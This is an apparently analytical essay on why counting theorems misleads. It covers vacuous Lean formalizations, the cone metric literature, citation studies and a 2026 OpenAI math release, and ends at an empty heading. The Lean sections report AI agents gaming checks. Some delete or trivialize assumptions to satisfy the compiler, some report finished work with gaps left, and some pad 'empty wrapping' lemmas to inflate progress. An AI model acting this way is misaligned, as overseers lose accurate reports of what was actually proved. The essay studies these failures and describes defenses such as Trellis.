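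Rewarding a translator for producing statements that Lean accepts may make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues also tested Codex, an OpenAI coding agent built on GPT-5, which retried each exercise until Lean accepted the result or its budget ran out. Lean accepted at least one statement for 95.5% of the exercises, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5 in single attempts. The judge rated a larger share of Codex's files faithful than GPT-5's (51.2% against 45.1%), but also a larger share vacuous (4.6% against 2.2%). The comparison is imperfect because Codex also produced files for some exercises on which GPT-5 had produced nothing. However, Hirtz and colleagues report that when a model gets only compiler errors as feedback, it often removes the errors by deleting assumptions or making them trivial, which would explain the rise in vacuous files.

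### Automated judges

A more thorough approach is to have a second AI system compare each formal statement with the original. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, tested this on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. They let a translation model called Herald make up to 128 attempts at each problem in the test half. An automated judge accepted 97.5% of the translations, while human Lean experts accepted 62.7%. For a second translator, Kimina, the judge accepted 98.4% and the experts 90.6%. These figures cover translation errors of every kind, of which vacuous statements are only some.

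Part of the gap arises because the experts looked only at the first translation that Lean accepted, whereas the judge had up to 128 to choose from, and a later attempt may have been right. When each translator had a single attempt, the judge mostly accepted fewer translations than the experts did. For Herald, for example, the judge accepted 49.6% and the experts accepted 55.3%.

Even a strict judge will sometimes accept a bad translation, and repeated attempts give a translator more chances for that to happen. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of bad translations, and its mistakes were independent, a translator with 128 bad attempts would get at least one past it about 92% of the time. A research group that generated theorems in bulk and kept whatever its judge approved would face the same problem.

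Counting proofs of oversimplified problems can raise a final score substantially. Ospanov and colleagues ran Kimina with a prover, Goedel-V2, on the original test problems. The pair scored 77.5% when every accepted proof counted, but 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems earned no credit.

AI judges are still useful for deciding what people should read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 problems with known errors. It caught 87% of the errors when it had time to reason, but only 30% of its alarms were correct.

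### Deferring the hard part

Counting the steps towards a target statement can mislead even when the statement is sound. In *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, Pegden (2026) describes early experiments in which AI agents tried to translate published proofs into Lean. Some agents reported that they had finished while gaps remained. Others proved statements that rested on one wrong definition deep in the code. After Pegden guarded against both problems, the agents failed in a third way, which Pegden calls "empty wrapping".

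Suppose the target is T and the hard part of its proof is a claim H. An agent can prove the lemma "if H, then T" and report that it has reduced the problem to H. It can then restate H as H′, prove "if H′, then H", and report another reduction. Every lemma is valid, but H is no closer to being proved. In one of Pegden's experiments, a file grew to thousands of lines in this way. Nearly every lemma in it depended on an unproved assumption, which the agents renamed and restated for about 150 rounds.

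Simple measures did not reveal the problem. The number of lines rose, as it would in a successful project. Counting the gaps marked with "sorry" did not help, because one "sorry" can stand in for an entire proof. An agent can also remove that "sorry" by making the missing claim an assumption of the theorem, which Lean does not treat as a gap. A theorem count would be the worst measure, because each repackaging adds a valid theorem.

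Researchers in alignment theory also prove conditional results, such as "if the training process has this property, then the system is safe." Such a theorem is progress if the property is easier to establish or test than safety itself. If the property is just safety under another name, the theorem adds nothing, but Lean would still accept it because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

Pegden's answer is a system called Trellis. An agent that cannot prove a step may split it into smaller ones. Other agents must first agree that each new step is a real refinement, matches its Lean version and has a convincing proof in ordinary language. Trellis measures progress by counting the milestones from the original plan that have complete proofs, meaning that every step down to the next milestone below is proved. Splitting a step never creates a new milestone, so agents cannot raise the score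 by adding lemmas.

The system took about two days to formalize a 2026 paper by Domagoj Bradač on Ramsey numbers, which concern the patterns that any large enough network must contain. The number of theorems and lemmas grew from 20 to 119, while the number of finished milestones rose from 0 to 20, with a stall of about 20 rounds. The paper has five main results, so counting all 119 theorems and lemmas would overstate its content many times over, even though every lemma was needed or at least harmless.

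### Looking for contradictory assumptions

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses a mechanical test for contradictions like the one in C6. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion in a finished proof with an opaque proposition (a name with no definition or known properties in Lean) and checks whether the proof still compiles. A proof of C6 that didn't rely on the contradiction would no longer compile, because it has to construct ubiquitous words. The proof from period 0 would still compile, because a contradiction implies any proposition.

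The test caught an error in Mei and Douglas's translation of a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry lists the complex zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral, ordered by absolute value. The Lean version instead required their real parts to keep increasing, which is impossible because the function has zeros with positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. The Lean proof compiled, and all the AI judges that Mei and Douglas compared had accepted the statement as faithful.

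The test needs a finished proof, so it cannot screen a list of open problems. It misses contradictory assumptions if the proof does not use the contradiction. It also misses the two self-answering questions above, because their proofs do depend on the form of the conclusion. Mei and Douglas therefore also check whether a trivial command can prove the theorem, but some legitimate theorems have trivial proofs. On 617 statements from research projects, their vacuity checks raised 12 alarms, of which 8 were false.

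Mei and Douglas combine these checks with AI judges and numerical tests. On their own data, 4.8% of the statements that passed the combination were wrong, compared with 15.7% of those that passed a GPT-5.5 judge alone. But the combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements. The numerical tests compare both sides of a formula at sample points, and much of alignment theory has no formulas that can be tested this way.

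An example that satisfies all the assumptions also shows directly that they don't contradict each other. For the corrected C6, …abbabbabb… is such an example when n is 1. A theorem about corrigible agents could likewise come with a proof that at least one agent meets its definition of "corrigible". This would show only that the theorem is not vacuous. If the only agent that met the definition was one that never does anything, the theorem would be nearly as useless as a vacuous one.

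### Fixing the statements before proving starts

People can also approve the statements first and then prevent the provers from changing them without further approval. Before Trellis starts proving, it identifies the definitions that affect what the main results mean and shows them to a person. If an agent later changes one, the person has to approve it again. In the Ramsey project, only nine of the 156 items needed this protection, namely the five main results and four definitions. The person could ignore the other 147, because a mistake in them might stop a proof from working but could not change what the main results meant.

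This prevents agents from quietly making a problem easier, but it also preserves any mistake the reviewer misses. Lee and colleagues, a team of mathematicians and advanced graduate students, found review the slowest part of their project, even for textbook exercises. One of their handwritten statements put the factors of a product in the wrong order, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught it. Another error came from the textbook, where an exercise allowed n = 1 although it makes sense only for n ≥ 2. The Lean version copied the error, and the AI prover Aristotle exposed it by finding a counterexample.

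A reviewer can approve a formal statement most easily when there is something to compare it with. The Ramsey project had a published paper, and the four definitions were short and standard. In alignment theory, many definitions are still in dispute, and freezing them early could do harm because researchers often discover through failed proofs that a definition is wrong. A group that then revised its definitions might have to discard theorems it had already counted.

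## Cone metric spaces, a field of more than 300 papers that mostly reduced to known theorems

A theorem can be redundant even if its formal statement means exactly what its author intended and its proof is valid and far from trivial. A well-documented example comes from fixed point theory, a branch of mathematical analysis, in the papers on cone metric spaces. People wrote these papers by hand, mostly in the decade after 2007.

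### Banach's theorem

A metric on a set X assigns a distance d(x, y) to each pair of points. Distances are never negative, are zero only between a point and itself, are the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). X is complete if every Cauchy sequence (one whose terms eventually get as close together as you like) converges to a point of X. A map T from X to itself is a contraction if some constant k < 1 satisfies d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ k·d(x, y) for all x and y.

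In 1922 Stefan Banach proved that every contraction T on a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, a point p with T(p) = p. The proof has three steps.

1. Start at any point x₀ and apply T repeatedly to get x₁ = T(x₀), x₂ = T(x₁) and so on. Each jump is at most k times as long as the one before.
2. The lengths of the jumps therefore shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, so the sequence is Cauchy and converges to some point p.
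3. Since T is continuous, T(p) = p. If q were another fixed point, then d(p, q) = d(T(p), T(q)) ≤ k·d(p, q), which is possible only if d(p, q) = 0.

Banach's theorem is useful well beyond this setting. Karapınar (2022), in *A Survey on the Fixed Point Theorems via Admissible Mapping*, notes that mathematicians can rewrite certain differential equations as fixed point problems, and the theorem then shows that there is exactly one solution. The proof also gives a way to find it.

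### Distances that are vectors

Hundreds of researchers have tried to extend Banach's theorem, according to *A New Survey* (Aleksić, Kadelburg and colleagues, 2018). Some weakened the contraction condition. Others broadened the kind of space, for example to cone metric spaces, where distances are vectors instead of numbers. Mathematicians used similar distances in the mid-20th century, mostly in numerical analysis, presumably because a vector can track the error in several quantities at once. Interest grew after *Cone metric spaces and fixed point theorems of contractive mappings* (Huang and Zhang, 2007) reintroduced the idea under its present name.

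Distances in a cone metric space are vectors, and a cone determines when one is smaller than another. A cone C is a closed set of vectors, containing more than just 0, with two properties. Adding vectors in C, or multiplying them by nonnegative numbers, always gives another vector in C. If v and −v are both in C, then v = 0. We write u ≼ v when v − u is in C. In the plane, C could be the first quadrant, including its edges. Then u ≼ v when neither coordinate of u exceeds the matching coordinate of v. So (1, 3) ≼ (2, 4), but neither of (1, 3) and (2, 2) is smaller than the other.

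A cone metric d takes values in C and obeys the same rules as an ordinary metric, with ≼ in place of ≤. A sequence xₙ converges to x if, for every vector c in the interior of the cone, c − d(xₙ, x) is eventually in the interior. A cone contraction satisfies d(T(x), T(y)) ≼ k·d(x, y) for some k < 1. Huang and Zhang proved the counterpart of Banach's theorem for these maps. Their theorem looks more general than his, since ordinary distances are the case in which the vectors have only one coordinate.

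### The reduction

Choose any vector e in the interior of the cone. For a vector v in the cone, let ‖v‖ₑ be the smallest number λ ≥ 0 for which v ≼ λe. In other words, it is the number of copies of e needed to cover v. Some multiple of e always covers v because e is in the interior. Now define

D(x, y) = ‖d(x, y)‖ₑ.

The new distance D is a number, and it has three properties.

- **D is an ordinary metric.** If d(x, y) ≼ λe and d(y, z) ≼ μe, then d(x, z) ≼ (λ + μ)e, which gives the triangle inequality. If D(x, y) = 0, then d(x, y) ≼ 0, so d(x, y) = 0 and x = y. Symmetry is immediate.
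- **D has the same convergent and Cauchy sequences as d.** Suppose D(xₙ, x) tends to 0. Given any c in the interior of the cone, a small enough multiple of e lies below c, and d(xₙ, x) eventually lies below that multiple. Conversely, every positive multiple of e is itself a possible choice of c, so convergence under d forces D(xₙ, x) to 0. The same argument works for Cauchy sequences, so D is complete whenever d is.
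- **A cone contraction is an ordinary contraction with the same constant.** If d(x, y) ≼ λe, then d(T(x), T(y)) ≼ k·d(x, y) ≼ kλe. Hence D(T(x), T(y)) ≤ k·D(x, y).

Banach's original theorem now applies to D and gives the fixed point. Nobody needs to repeat its proof with vectors.

For example, let the cone be the first quadrant of the plane and let e = (1, 1). Let X be the real numbers, with d(x, y) = (|x − y|, 3|x − y|) and T(x) = x/2. The smallest multiple of (1, 1) that is at least (a, 3a) in both coordinates is 3a(1, 1), so D(x, y) = 3|x − y|. The points 2 and 6 are at vector distance (4, 12), and D(2, 6) = 12. T moves them to 1 and 3, which are at vector distance (2, 6), and D(1, 3) = 6. Both distances halve, and applying T repeatedly converges to the fixed point 0. With e = (1, 3), D(x, y) would be |x − y|.

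This cone metric is Huang and Zhang's first example, with 3 as the multiplier in the second coordinate. *Some Notes on the paper "The Equivalence of Cone Metric Spaces and Metric Spaces"* (2011) uses the usual length of a vector instead of ‖·‖ₑ and gets √10·|x − y|, which is again just a multiple of the ordinary distance.

Huang and Zhang also gave an example of a map that is a contraction under a cone metric but not under Euclidean distance. This is consistent with the reduction, which shows only that some ordinary metric, not necessarily the Euclidean one, makes the map a contraction. The example may still have made cone metrics look more general than ordinary metrics.

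### How mathematicians noticed

Criticism began within three years. Khamsi (2010), in *Remarks on Cone Metric Spaces and Fixed Point Theorems of Contractive Mappings*, concluded that most of the new results were "merely copies of the classical ones". Khamsi measured vectors with the space's original norm (notion of length), which complicated the argument. Huang and Zhang had assumed that their cone was "normal", meaning that for some constant K, 0 ≼ u ≼ v implies that u is at most K times as long as v. With the original norm, n applications of T multiply distances by at most Kkⁿ. If K = 4 and k = ½, one application could double a distance, though three applications at least halve it. Khamsi therefore had to prove a version of Banach's theorem for slightly looser spaces, using almost the same proof as the classical one. Using ‖·‖ₑ avoids this difficulty because K is always 1.

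Other authors had meanwhile dropped the assumption of normality, which made their proofs more complicated, but Aleksić and colleagues show that this complication was avoidable. For example, the cone might be the nonnegative functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with a function's length defined as its greatest size plus its greatest slope. The function tⁿ/n lies between 0 and the constant 1/n, which shrinks to 0, but the length of tⁿ/n stays above 1 because its slope reaches 1 at t = 1. So the cone is not normal. If e is the constant function 1, however, ‖tⁿ/n‖ₑ = 1/n, which does shrink to 0. The extra difficulty came from the choice of norm, so the length or difficulty of a proof was a poor guide to whether its theorem was new.

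Asadi, Vaezpour and Soleimani (2011) asked in *Metrizability of Cone Metric spaces* whether cone metric spaces were a real generalization. They answered no, proving that every cone metric has an equivalent ordinary metric that satisfies the same contraction conditions.

In the same year, Haghi, Rezapour and Shahzad (2011), in *Some fixed point generalizations are not real generalizations*, used a single lemma to show this for some theorems of a different family. These theorems give conditions for two maps, T and f, to have a coincidence point, where T(x) = f(x). A typical one assumes that |T(x) − T(y)| ≤ k·|f(x) − f(y)| (or the same with a general metric) and that every value of T is also a value of f. The lemma states that for any map f on X, there is a subset A of X on which f takes each of its values exactly once. A can be built by choosing, for each value of f, one point where f takes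 that value.

The lemma turns a problem about two maps into a problem about one. Let f(x) = x² and T(x) = x²/4 + 3 on the real numbers. We can take A to be the nonnegative numbers. On A, t = x² determines x, so we can define a map h that sends f(x) to T(x), namely h(t) = t/4 + 3. This h is an ordinary contraction with constant ¼ and fixed point t = 4. The matching point of A is x = 2, where T(2) = f(2) = 4. Given Banach's theorem, the two-map version takes a few lines to prove. Haghi and colleagues warned authors to make sure their generalizations were real.

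More such papers followed. Bekeshie and Naidu's *Recent Fixed Point Theorems for T-Contractive Mappings and T-Weak (Almost) Contractions* (2013) found that another group of theorems, in both metric and cone metric spaces, was equivalent to earlier results. Such papers also raise the theorem count, because showing that a theorem is redundant requires proving another one.

Researchers kept publishing anyway. By 2018 there were more than 300 papers, according to Aleksić and colleagues, who listed most of them. They derived the cone versions of seven well-known contraction conditions from the ordinary versions in a single proof. They judged that most of the fixed point results followed directly from ordinary metric spaces, but did not count how many of the papers were redundant.

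They also describe "hybrid" spaces, which combine a cone with another change to the definition of a metric. For example, a cone b-metric relaxes the triangle inequality to d(x, z) ≼ s(d(x, y) + d(y, z)) for some s ≥ 1. The same choice of e turns it into an ordinary b-metric, which mathematicians had already studied. The survey names five kinds of hybrid space. Pairing each with the seven contraction conditions gives 35 candidate theorems, and whoever proved one could truthfully say that nobody had published it before. A program that writes papers could fill in such a grid much faster than people did.

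### Results that may not reduce

Aleksić and colleagues do not dismiss the whole field. They give examples in which replacing d with D does not obviously work.

One example is a theorem with a condition of the form d(T(x), T(y)) ≼ φ(u), where u is one of a few distances between the points and their images, and φ is a function that makes each nonzero vector smaller. D reduces a vector to a single number, but φ may depend on the whole vector, so the condition cannot be translated directly. Another example is a cone version of Caristi's fixed point theorem, which does not require a contraction. Mathematicians know how to reduce it to the original when ‖·‖ₑ is additive for some choice of e, but Aleksić and colleagues leave the general case open.

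Their third example is weaker than they suggest. It replaces the constant k with a linear map A, so that d(T(x), T(y)) ≼ A(d(x, y)). A must send the cone into itself and have a spectral radius (roughly, its long-run growth rate) below 1. They argue that switching to ‖·‖ₑ cannot help, which is true for an arbitrary e, but we can choose e to suit A.

Suppose A sends (a, b) to (a/2 + 3b, b/2), so its spectral radius is ½. If e = (1, 1), then A(e) = (3.5, 0.5), so D could grow by a factor of 3.5. If e = (10, 1), then A(e) = (8, 0.5) ≼ 0.8e. In that case d(x, y) ≼ λe implies d(T(x), T(y)) ≼ 0.8λe, so T is an ordinary contraction with constant 0.8. The same idea works in any complete normed space. For any r between the spectral radius and 1, we can replace e with e + A(e)/r + A²(e)/r² + … , and applying A to this sum gives at most r times the sum. Even specialists writing about redundancy can miss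 a reduction this short.

A theorem that reduces to a known one may still have some practical value. The vector version of Banach's estimate bounds the error in each coordinate separately, while D keeps only one number. Someone doing a numerical calculation might want the separate bounds. That makes vector distances worth keeping as a tool, though it doesn't require a new paper for each contraction condition.

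### Slight generalizations in the wider field

Cone metric spaces are a small part of fixed point theory. Karapınar estimates that researchers in the wider field have announced thousands of new results in three decades. Most presented their results as generalizations, but Karapınar considers them mainly slight ones, with proofs that mostly imitate Banach's three steps. In the abstract of a later talk, *Discussions on the recent results in metric fixed point theory*, Karapınar adds that a substantial part of the new results overlaps with old ones, but also stresses that the theory can solve many real problems.

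Some mathematicians responded by trying to unify the literature. In 2012 Samet and colleagues introduced the condition α(x, y)·d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ ψ(d(x, y)), where α and ψ are functions the user can choose. Setting α = 1 and ψ(t) = kt gives Banach's condition. Setting α to 0 for some pairs of points exempts them, so one theorem can cover several families that authors had treated separately. Such a theorem can make dozens of others unnecessary, but it adds only one to the count. The new condition also gave authors something new to vary, and Karapınar's survey defines "triangular α-admissible", "α-orbital admissible" and "triangular α-orbital admissible" maps.

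### New theorems about numbers that chemists rarely need

Chemical graph theory has a related problem, although its theorems need not be redundant. The field represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A topological index is a number calculated from this graph that chemists hope will help predict a property such as boiling point.

One of these numbers is the Gutman index. Each pair of atoms contributes the product of three counts: the bonds at the first atom, the bonds at the second, and the bonds on the shortest path between them. The index is the sum of these products. It is 19 for butane, a chain of four carbon atoms, and 15 for isobutane, in which three carbons surround a fourth. So the index distinguishes two molecules with the same atoms.

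Each new index raises mathematical questions, such as which graph with n points has the largest value, which tree has the smallest, and what the bounds are for graphs without triangles. The answers can be correct, new and hard to prove, but they matter to chemistry only if the index does. Gutman (2021), in *Gutman index*, describes numerous publications on the index and calls its practical applicability minor. Ma, Dehmer and colleagues (2022), in *The usefulness of topological indices*, criticize the huge number of graph measures more broadly. They argue that many do not characterize graphs meaningfully, partly because authors chose redundant quantities or defined new ones without much reflection.

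A filter for novelty would therefore reject many cone metric papers but accept a new bound on an index that nobody uses. Alignment theory could have both problems. A researcher could generalize a known theorem about rational agents to agents with vector-valued goals, and a reader might later find that a suitable choice of weights reduces the new theorem to the old one. Another researcher could define a "corrigibility index" and prove sharp bounds on it, although no developer would calculate it for a real system.

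### Why people kept publishing

Nobody seems to have studied why mathematicians wrote these papers, so any explanation is partly a guess. Chu and Evans (2021) say in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that publishing many papers is the surest way to win tenure and promotion, and that universities and countries also compare themselves by how much they produce. These incentives would favour any topic in which a new theorem is easy to prove.

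Researchers in fixed point theory could reuse a standard proof and combine existing definitions to produce new statements. A referee could follow the proof and confirm that nobody had published the exact statement, but to see that it was redundant, the referee also had to find the right ordinary metric or know the paper that had found it. Researchers kept publishing such results even after the reductions appeared, perhaps because they could point to the few results that did not reduce to known theorems.

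In chemical graph theory, the link to molecules may have made an index look useful before anyone had tested it. Mathematicians could also value the questions for their own sake, which is reasonable as long as nobody counts the answers as progress in chemistry.

### Whether larger fields progress more slowly

Redundant papers waste their authors' time and could also make good papers harder to find. Chu and Evans looked for this kind of effect across all of science. They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects, and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

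They expected large fields to get stuck for two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which discourages authors from straying far from those papers. When new ideas arrive too quickly, they also compete for attention, and none spreads through the whole field.

The citation data fit these predictions. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and measured the correlation between consecutive years' rankings, with 1 meaning identical order. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

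They also used a disruption index, which scores a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if later papers tend to cite both. The table gives their estimates for fields of three sizes. "Highly disruptive" means a score in the top 5% of all papers.

| Papers published in the field that year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive |
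|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

These are correlations, and large fields also tend to be old ones. The *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* controls for the year and for fixed differences between subjects. With those controls, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation of the rankings by about 0.09, roughly the effect of 15 years of ageing. The uncorrected figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so most of the raw difference may have other causes. A stable list of famous papers doesn't prove stagnation either. Few people would call molecular biology stagnant, yet Chu and Evans point out that the same 1976 article has been the most cited in that field every year since 1982.

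Researchers published a little over 300 papers on cone metric spaces in 11 years, or about 30 a year, far fewer than in any of the fields in the table. Field size therefore cannot explain why most of that work reduced to known theorems. Redundant work can accumulate in a small field too, and alignment theory is also small.

Later research partly supports the finding about stable rankings. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, used a different database and also found that lists of the 50 most-cited papers had become more stable. In their simulation, exponential growth in the number of papers was enough to produce the effect. In another simulation, from *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), turnover among the cited papers instead rose by 26% when the literature grew from 200 papers to 800 and each reader's time stayed fixed. However, the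 correlation between a paper's quality and its citations fell from 0.95 to 0.74.

The disruption results are more disputed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Petersen and colleagues, challenges the index itself, because scores would be expected to fall as the literature grows and there is more to cite, even if research stayed equally original. The Economist reported in August 2026 on a critique in Nature of a well-known 2023 study by Michael Park and colleagues, which had found a steep decline in disruption since the 1950s. The database listed many older papers as having no references, which automatically gave them the maximum score if anyone cited them. The critics sampled 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. According to VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, correcting such errors removes almost the whole decline. Park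 and colleagues reply that a meaningful decline remains.

Chu and Evans used the same kind of index, though the critique was not aimed at them. If missing references were most common in early years, when fields were small, their table may exaggerate the effect of field size. Their rankings of most-cited papers do not depend on the index.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of trends in disruption. Most report a decline, including some that use no citation data. Park is a co-author, so the list comes from one side of the dispute. In one of the studies, which covers 41 million papers published from 1965 to 2020, the share that scored as disruptive fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, decades of growth in the number of papers brought no increase in the number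 of highly disruptive ones.

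## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the dispute over counting solved problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, all by an AI model it had not released. By comparison, the literature on cone metric spaces grew by about 30 papers a year. Many of the manuscripts address questions that mathematicians had cared about for decades, so people argued less about redundancy than about how much the model had achieved and whether a number of solved problems was the right way to express it.

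### One release, several totals

The manuscripts report progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*; Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

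Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke the results down in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release, and Xena examined the accompanying Lean code in November. The table combines their figures with OpenAI's. Some of the approximate numbers come from converting percentages.

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts posted | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after the first withdrawals | 719 |
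| Problems with a solution or some progress | 372 |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 325 |
| Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result | about 250 |
| Problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved | about 234 |
| Problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important | 90 |
| Results that might earn a person a Fields Medal | at least 3 |

There are about three times as many manuscripts as full solutions, and even a specialist can confuse the two numbers. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) described each of the 722 manuscripts as solving a famous open problem, although Häggström is a mathematician who had spent years on some of the questions in the release.

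The choice of unit can also change which subject seems to have advanced most. OpenAI sorted related manuscripts into families, one for each of the 372 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 37 families in combinatorics, with 50 papers, and 26 selected families from logic, quantum computing, probability and a few other areas, with 65 papers. The mixed group therefore has more papers than combinatorics but covers fewer problems.

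"Progress" covers results of very different kinds. One manuscript concerns the number of steps a computer needs to multiply two n × n grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and the manuscript lowers the exponent to 9/4. The exponent cannot go below 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps. A bound of 9/4 does not settle whether the exponent can get arbitrarily close to 2, so the result counts as an advance but not as a solved problem.

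The success rate depends on these choices too. The model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate may reflect a different choice of problems rather than a worse model. Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. That goes too far, because OpenAI published the number of attempts. But Marcus was right that the company had revealed little about its method, since it shared prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs.

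### Errors and shared foundations

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but the shared error shows that the manuscripts are not independent. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) also depends on two other manuscripts from the release, so the total would drop by at least two if either of those failed.

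None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some results without it could have problems. Lean code makes a result safer, but only if the theorem in the code is the one being claimed. Manuscript 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive result in itself, but not the conjecture.

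Someone also has to run a proof's code before counting the proof. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena reported in November that for many of OpenAI's manuscripts, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements and run the code, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

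### A result that soon lost part of its point

The most celebrated manuscript concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the centre line, where the real part is ½. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin sliver at the edges. The model proved, in 199 pages, that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

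The new theorem tightens the bound on the error in the standard formula for predicting how many primes lie below x. It limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician who thought a person who had done this would win a Fields Medal at once.

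A tally of theorems gives this result the same weight as any other in the release, even though part of it has since become redundant. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. If every zero has real part ½, none has a real part above 7/8, so that part of the October theorem now follows in one line. The manuscript also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … , and the Riemann hypothesis alone does not imply that part. A cumulative count would include both theorems without adjusting for the overlap.

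### Solving as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, almost four weeks before the release, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating such problems as a benchmark. They thought this harmed mathematics, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

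The number of solved problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. A person who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas and explain them well enough to convince other experts, so by the time everyone agreed that the problem was solved, several people understood why. A model can now produce a long proof from one prompt before anyone has understood any of it. Companies gain attention from each solution whether or not anybody learns from it, so Goodhart's law would predict that the proxy fails in this way.

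William Thurston, another Fields medallist, expressed a similar view in his well-known essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Thurston thought that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. A student can understand a derivative as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as the best straight-line approximation near a point, and someone who knows all three can do more than someone who knows only the formal definition. Thurston wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

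Thurston used his career as evidence. As a young mathematician, he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other people were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought interesting questions remained, but the papers were hard for outsiders to learn from, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. In later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time on lectures, notes and background material. He proved fewer theorems as a result, but many more people joined in.

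This account describes one way a rising theorem count could slow later progress, but it is one person's view of two fields, so it cannot show that rapid proving usually drives people away. A model that answers hundreds of questions in a day could also drive away graduate students, whom The Straits Times describes as especially exposed.

Terence Tao, one of the signatories, takes a similar position in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). His earlier essay, *What is Good Mathematics?* (2007), does not reduce good mathematics to any single measure, including understanding. It lists more than twenty qualities that good mathematics can have, including solving a major problem, explaining a subject well and asking a fruitful question. Tao also describes how a field can go wrong when its members pursue only a few of them. One symptom is a growing number of generalizations made for their own sake,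 which fits the cone metric papers. Another is a collection of ad hoc solutions to unrelated problems, which would be a fair worry about a release covering 372 problems unless people find connections among the proofs.

### Too many papers to read

Someone has to read the proofs to find those connections, but proofs can appear much faster than people absorb them. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, reported that many mathematicians were in no rush to read OpenAI's papers. They may have doubted the value of the results, had their own work to do, or been waiting for someone to write a clearer version.

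Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, had already faced this problem. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) covered the release in the same week as a new cap on submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may post two papers a month, so one submitter would need 30 years to post 722. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow topics. The cap did not affect OpenAI, which used the code-sharing site GitHub.

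The cap protects moderators' time, but it treats a proof of a famous conjecture the same as a routine generalization. It also gives authors a reason to put several theorems into one long paper, which makes the number of papers an even worse guide to the number of results. Total submissions rose despite the cap, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

### The value of a proof that few people understand

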